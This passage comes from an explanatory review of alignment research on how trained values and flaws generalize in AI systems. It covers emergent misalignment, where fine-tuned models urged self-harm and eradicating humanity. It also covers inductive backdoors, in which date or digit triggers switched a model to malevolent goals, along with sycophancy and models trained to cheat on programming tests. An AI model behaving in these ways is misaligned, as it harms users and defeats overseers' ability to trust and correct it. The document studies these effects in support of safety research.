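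Byrnes reconciles the two sides partly by asking how closely people supervise the AI. As Byrnes reads it, Soares and Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that discovers things on its own, as humanity did. Its discoveries create options that its training never covered, as contraception and video games did for humans. Methods for finding the truth still work in these new situations because the world still provides feedback. For example, a proof checker can correct an AI's mathematics without human help, but moral philosophy has no such checker. People can supply some of the missing feedback if they keep judging the AI's behaviour as new options appear. Byrnes is still mostly pessimistic.

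New knowledge can also make a goal unclear without replacing it. *Value generalisation theory of change* calls this model splintering, in which the AI adopts a better model of the world where its old goal may no longer be well defined. "Prevent human suffering" is clear enough in typical situations, but nobody can define "human" or "suffering" precisely for every possible future. For the fourth premise to hold, the AI would have to extend these concepts the way people would want, and people may not have decided that yet.

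### Does alignment need a science of internal structure?

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how training data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour in new situations. Most alignment methods change the data or the feedback, so they influence this structure only indirectly. Two models can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently and generalize differently, so behavioural tests alone can't establish safety.

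They also argue that training could go wrong even if the data singled out the intended behaviour as the best solution. Their argument comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks. It considers a Bayesian learner, which gives each solution a probability based on the data. Compare a simple solution that misses part of what people intended with a complex one that captures all of it. After $n$ examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

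$$\log\frac{P(\text{simple})}{P(\text{complex})}\approx\Delta\lambda\,\log n-\Delta\ell\,n ,$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the complex solution and $\Delta\ell$ is the extra error per example of the simple one. The penalty for error grows faster than the penalty for complexity, so the complex solution wins eventually. If $\Delta\lambda=10$ and $\Delta\ell=0.01$, that takes about 9,100 examples. A smaller difference in error takes longer to matter, and a shortcut that fails only in rare situations adds very little error.

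Real networks don't learn by Bayesian inference, so this is an analogy with some experimental support. In one experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the formula suggests. The simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized the training data. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the intended behaviour is the simpler option. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that human values often won't be the simpler option, because they have many exceptions and subtle distinctions.

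They consider two alternative views. The first is that trial and error is enough, since engineers built today's AI with little theory of how networks generalize. They reply that tinkerers also built the early steam engines, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. AI systems may similarly push the world into conditions far from their training data.

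The maze experiments give the first view some support, because Brown and Young predicted preferences from training histories and observed choices without looking inside any network. They could do this only because they knew in advance which features might matter and could test every pair of objects. Nobody can list the features of every situation an advanced AI might meet, and some of those situations would be too dangerous to test.

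The second alternative is that networks are too complicated to understand, so effort should go into safeguards and policy instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that researchers have already found meaningful structure inside large language models with fairly simple tools. They also point out that the inside of a star once seemed the least accessible part of the universe, until physicists worked out its mechanism from outside observations. They concede that researchers may be able to understand networks to some extent, but not as well as safety requires.

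## Can the spread of trained values in language models be forecast?

Developers of language models need forecasts like the ones Brown and Young made for maze agents. These developers train models on examples of honesty or caution and rely on the trait to appear in conversations the examples never covered, but flaws can spread in the same way.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, only on computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice,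 risky financial advice and even harmless statements of odd taste in art and music.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score is $(r'-r)/(1-r)$, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models scored lowest. Qwen's low score may have a technical cause, since the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

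Most studies report only the percentage of misaligned answers to a small set of standard questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical percentages on the standard eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the standard questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. A useful forecast therefore has to specify which behaviour it covers.

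Trivial features of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the answer is a name that people used in the 19th century but not today. The model then behaved as if the current date were in the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of U.S. states as 38.

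The structure of human writing may explain this spread. Texts that use obsolete bird names also tend to mention telegraphs and describe a smaller United States. A model that has learned which traits occur together can generalize from one to the rest, much as seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. On this reading, insecure code also belongs to a cluster of traits, because someone who hands over unsafe code without a warning is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways.

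Betley and colleagues put the argument in Bayesian terms. The model could learn to be a 19th-century speaker everywhere, to be one only when the subject is birds, or to stay a modern assistant. After seeing data $D$, the probability of each option $h$ is

$$P(h\mid D)\propto P(D\mid h)\,P(h).$$

The data all but rule out the modern assistant. Even if it gave an obsolete name one time in ten, the chance of 208 in a row would be $10^{-208}$. The other two options fit the data equally well, as colour and shape did for the red squares and blue circles, so

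$$\frac{P(\text{everywhere}\mid D)}{P(\text{only birds}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{everywhere})}{P(\text{only birds})}.$$

The choice between them depends on the model's inductive bias, which is the right-hand side. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 had been trained on many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably none by people who adopt a 19th-century voice only when asked about birds. Betley and colleagues also cite an experiment with bad medical advice, in which a narrow version of the flaw required larger parameter changes than a broad one to fit the training data equally well.

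So the regularities of human text can determine how a model generalizes when the fine-tuning data are consistent with more than one outcome. But this is an explanation after the fact. Betley and colleagues offer no general theory of which traits will spread, and they suspect that one will be hard to find.

Two of their other experiments show why. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2* and later films. When told in a prompt that the year was 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals. The same actor plays a murderous robot in the first film, which is set in 1984. Someone would have had to think of that film to forecast this result. In the other experiment, a model learned to act like a US president when the prompt contained a string of digits with that president's number hidden in it. The model extended this rule to presidents missing from the training data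 in some training runs, but not in others that differed only in their random seed.

### Does a whole persona spread?

A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "sycophantic" (too eager to agree with the user). Many researchers explain emergent misalignment as a change of persona. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They trained some models on answers from an assistant told to be evil, and others on answers that were merely incorrect. The evil answers caused far more misalignment on other questions than the incorrect ones, which caused almost none. The models trained on evil answers also kept their scores on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't just become less able. The comparison is imperfect, though, because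 the evil answers also contained more malice for the models to copy.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea of a general evil persona. They showed that the original model's representations predict where misalignment will appear:

1. Run the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and average its internal activity to find their centre.
2. Measure how far each new prompt lies from that centre.
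3. Fine-tune the model and rate how evil its answers to the new prompts are.

Prompts closer to the centre got more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the centre and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer that worked best.

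Distance wouldn't matter if a persona applied equally everywhere. Li and colleagues found no consistent effect of distance when they instructed four of the original models to be evil. The correlation averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions on the same prompts. Training data with the same content produced about half as much misalignment when it looked like code as when it looked like advice.

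These findings are compatible with the idea of a cluster, because a model can learn many traits together and still express them most strongly where a question resembles its training. But adding random characters to a question often changed how evil the answers were, even though the question's meaning stayed the same, and distance did not predict those changes. Li and colleagues predicted them moderately well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, only after fitting a formula to the fine-tuned models' own answers to other questions.

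In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had similar success. The original model's activity on a question explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning, again with a formula fitted to some of those scores. They also found that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted its training data more closely.

### A line from one subject to another

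Suppose a developer finds that a model gives unsafe answers to medical questions and wants to know how often it will give unsafe advice about home repairs. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the rate of unsafe answers on one subject often predicts the rate on another. They call the subject of the training data "in-domain" and other subjects "out-of-domain".

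The relationship becomes a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces a percentage with a position on the normal distribution. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, the probit of a rate $p$ is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For example, 84% of the distribution lies below 1, so a rate of 84% becomes 1. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 16% becomes −1. The line is

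$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

If, for illustration, $\beta=0.6$ and $\alpha=-0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time (a probit of 1) has an out-of-domain probit of $-0.6+0.6\times1=0$, or a rate of 50%. If its in-domain rate is 50% (a probit of 0), its out-of-domain probit is $-0.6$, or a rate of 27%.

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, then plotted the rate of such answers in one subject against the rate in another. For 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted to all five models had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. Most changes in settings only moved a model along the line, so gentler training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour.

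A line that fits existing data well may still predict new data poorly. As a stricter test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of tests | 50 | 40 |
| Median $R^2$ | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative $R^2$ | 7 | 0 |
| Typical error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

$R^2$ can be negative, meaning the forecast does worse than guessing the average, when the rates barely vary. In percentage points, the two personas were about equally predictable. A 10-point error is small if the forecast is 50%, but it matters a lot if a developer wants to know whether the rate is 1% or 11%.

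The forecast also requires the model's in-domain rate, which developers can measure only after fine-tuning. The rate depends on the definition of unsafe. In the same set of medical and home-repair answers, 25.4% were unsafe by the study's own criteria and 4.3% by those of the original research on emergent misalignment. The straight-line relationship held under both definitions.

The line can change depending on which layers are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training only three neighbouring layers at a time. When models trained to give unsafe medical advice were asked about home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The researchers also compared pairs of models, across all subjects, that had learned the unsafe behaviour equally well. When both models gave unsafe answers in the training subject at least half the time, the one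 with its last layers trained typically gave 28 points less unsafe advice on other subjects. When both rarely gave unsafe answers in the training subject, the difference was often near zero. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers were trained, and nobody yet knows why it differs from unsafe advice in this way.

### From one value to another

A developer may also want to know whether training one value will strengthen or weaken another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

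They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and tested each trained model on all 66. They used both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour one answer over another. The tests were 11,188 invented dilemmas in which two values conflicted. If, for example, training on honesty closed half the remaining gap between a model's behaviour and perfect caution, the spread from honesty to caution was 0.5. A negative number meant training had made the model less cautious.

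To predict the spread, Liu and colleagues had each base model write answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets as the direction for that value. They then checked whether the effects of training spread more between values with similar directions.

The spread of trained values could be forecast moderately well. The best method based on internal activity reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured spread. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, so two values can sound alike without affecting each other much in training. A similarity measure could reach at most 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and spread is not. For example, training on honesty might make a model more cautious than training on caution makes it honest. A correlation of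 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, which is enough to choose promising experiments but not to replace them.

The models' tables of similarities between values matched much more closely, with correlations averaging 0.84. This extends to values the evidence that different models form related representations, although shared training data could explain the match here too. Even if two models' tables matched perfectly, most of the spread would remain unexplained, because similarity predicts it at only 0.45.

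The same directions also helped forecast whether a model would return to its trained values after replies that violated them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then tested the models in conversations with such replies inserted. Models trained on sets with more similar directions were more likely to return to their values, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no clear effect.

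### The same training, different results

The forecasts so far start from a finished model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same fine-tuning on insecure code to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during its original training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of the original training.

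Other abilities were just as unstable. In one test, models saw a series of sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. One model with 32 billion parameters got the final sum right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed steady throughout.

In another test directly relevant to clusters of traits, Wen and colleagues gave the model about 90 everyday facts about a historical figure, none of which was enough to identify him on its own. Late in training, the model could reliably name one such figure, Hitler, but its accuracy on questions that followed from his identity, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. They suspect that the representations linking insecure code to other bad behaviour appear and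 disappear in the same way.

If so, a forecast calibrated on one checkpoint may fail on the next, even though they share an architecture and nearly all their training data. Testing the checkpoint itself can help. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint that did well on their simple tests and one that did badly, then gave both the same further training. Afterward, the first resisted 53% of attacks in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to finish, and the second resisted 21%.

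### Why some training stays narrow

Some trained traits spread widely, as in emergent misalignment, but others stay in the context where they were trained. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which also influences every other role it plays. On their account, training that changes the default persona affects every role, while training in a role very different from it mostly changes that role.

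Zhao and colleagues tested this with system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. The trained behaviours included sycophancy and mentioning goblins. The goblin behaviour comes from a real case in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors when its model played a nerdy character, and the model began to mention goblins elsewhere. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under the training prompt and 10% on average under other prompts has a narrowness of 50 points.

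Across 120 fine-tuned models, the trained values usually spread least when the system prompt had moved the model's internal activity furthest from its default before fine-tuning. The correlation between this distance and the narrowness of the spread was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for individual questions, since in both cases the spread depends on closeness within the original model's representations.

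Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance deliberately. They trained a model to give its default answers while playing a "playful mentor", then taught it to cheat on programming tests in that role. Cheating was 18.5 points more common in the mentor role than elsewhere without the first step, but equally common with it. Conversely, penalizing changes to the default persona limited the spread of a behaviour. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned them in 39% of answers under other prompts. The penalty cut this to 4.5% without weakening the behaviour under the training prompt.

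This makes the account more useful for controlling spread than for predicting its exact size. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can rank training prompts by how narrow the results will be, but can't give a calibrated estimate of how far a particular behaviour will spread. They tested only fixed system prompts, so it's unclear whether the same holds when a role develops over a long conversation.

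### Traits and goals

The models in these prediction studies had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have. Most of the forecasts needed calibration on similar models or on the fine-tuned model itself, and researchers had to name each trait and write a test for it before they could forecast its spread.

Measuring a trait in this way doesn't show what goal, if any, the model is pursuing. Suppose one model gives unsafe repair advice because it imitates careless people, and another because it is trying to cause injuries. Both might do so in half their answers and lie on the same line. But if causing an injury took ten careful steps, the second model would carry them out, while the first would fail through carelessness. A forecaster couldn't use any of the rates above to distinguish the two models.

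The explanation from human text is also less informative the less an AI's situation resembles a human one. GPT-4.1 could fill in details of the 19th century because people who lived then wrote about it, but nobody has written from experience about being far more capable than every human. Much of what people have written about machines that capable is fiction, and the Terminator experiment suggests that a model can take its goals from such fiction.
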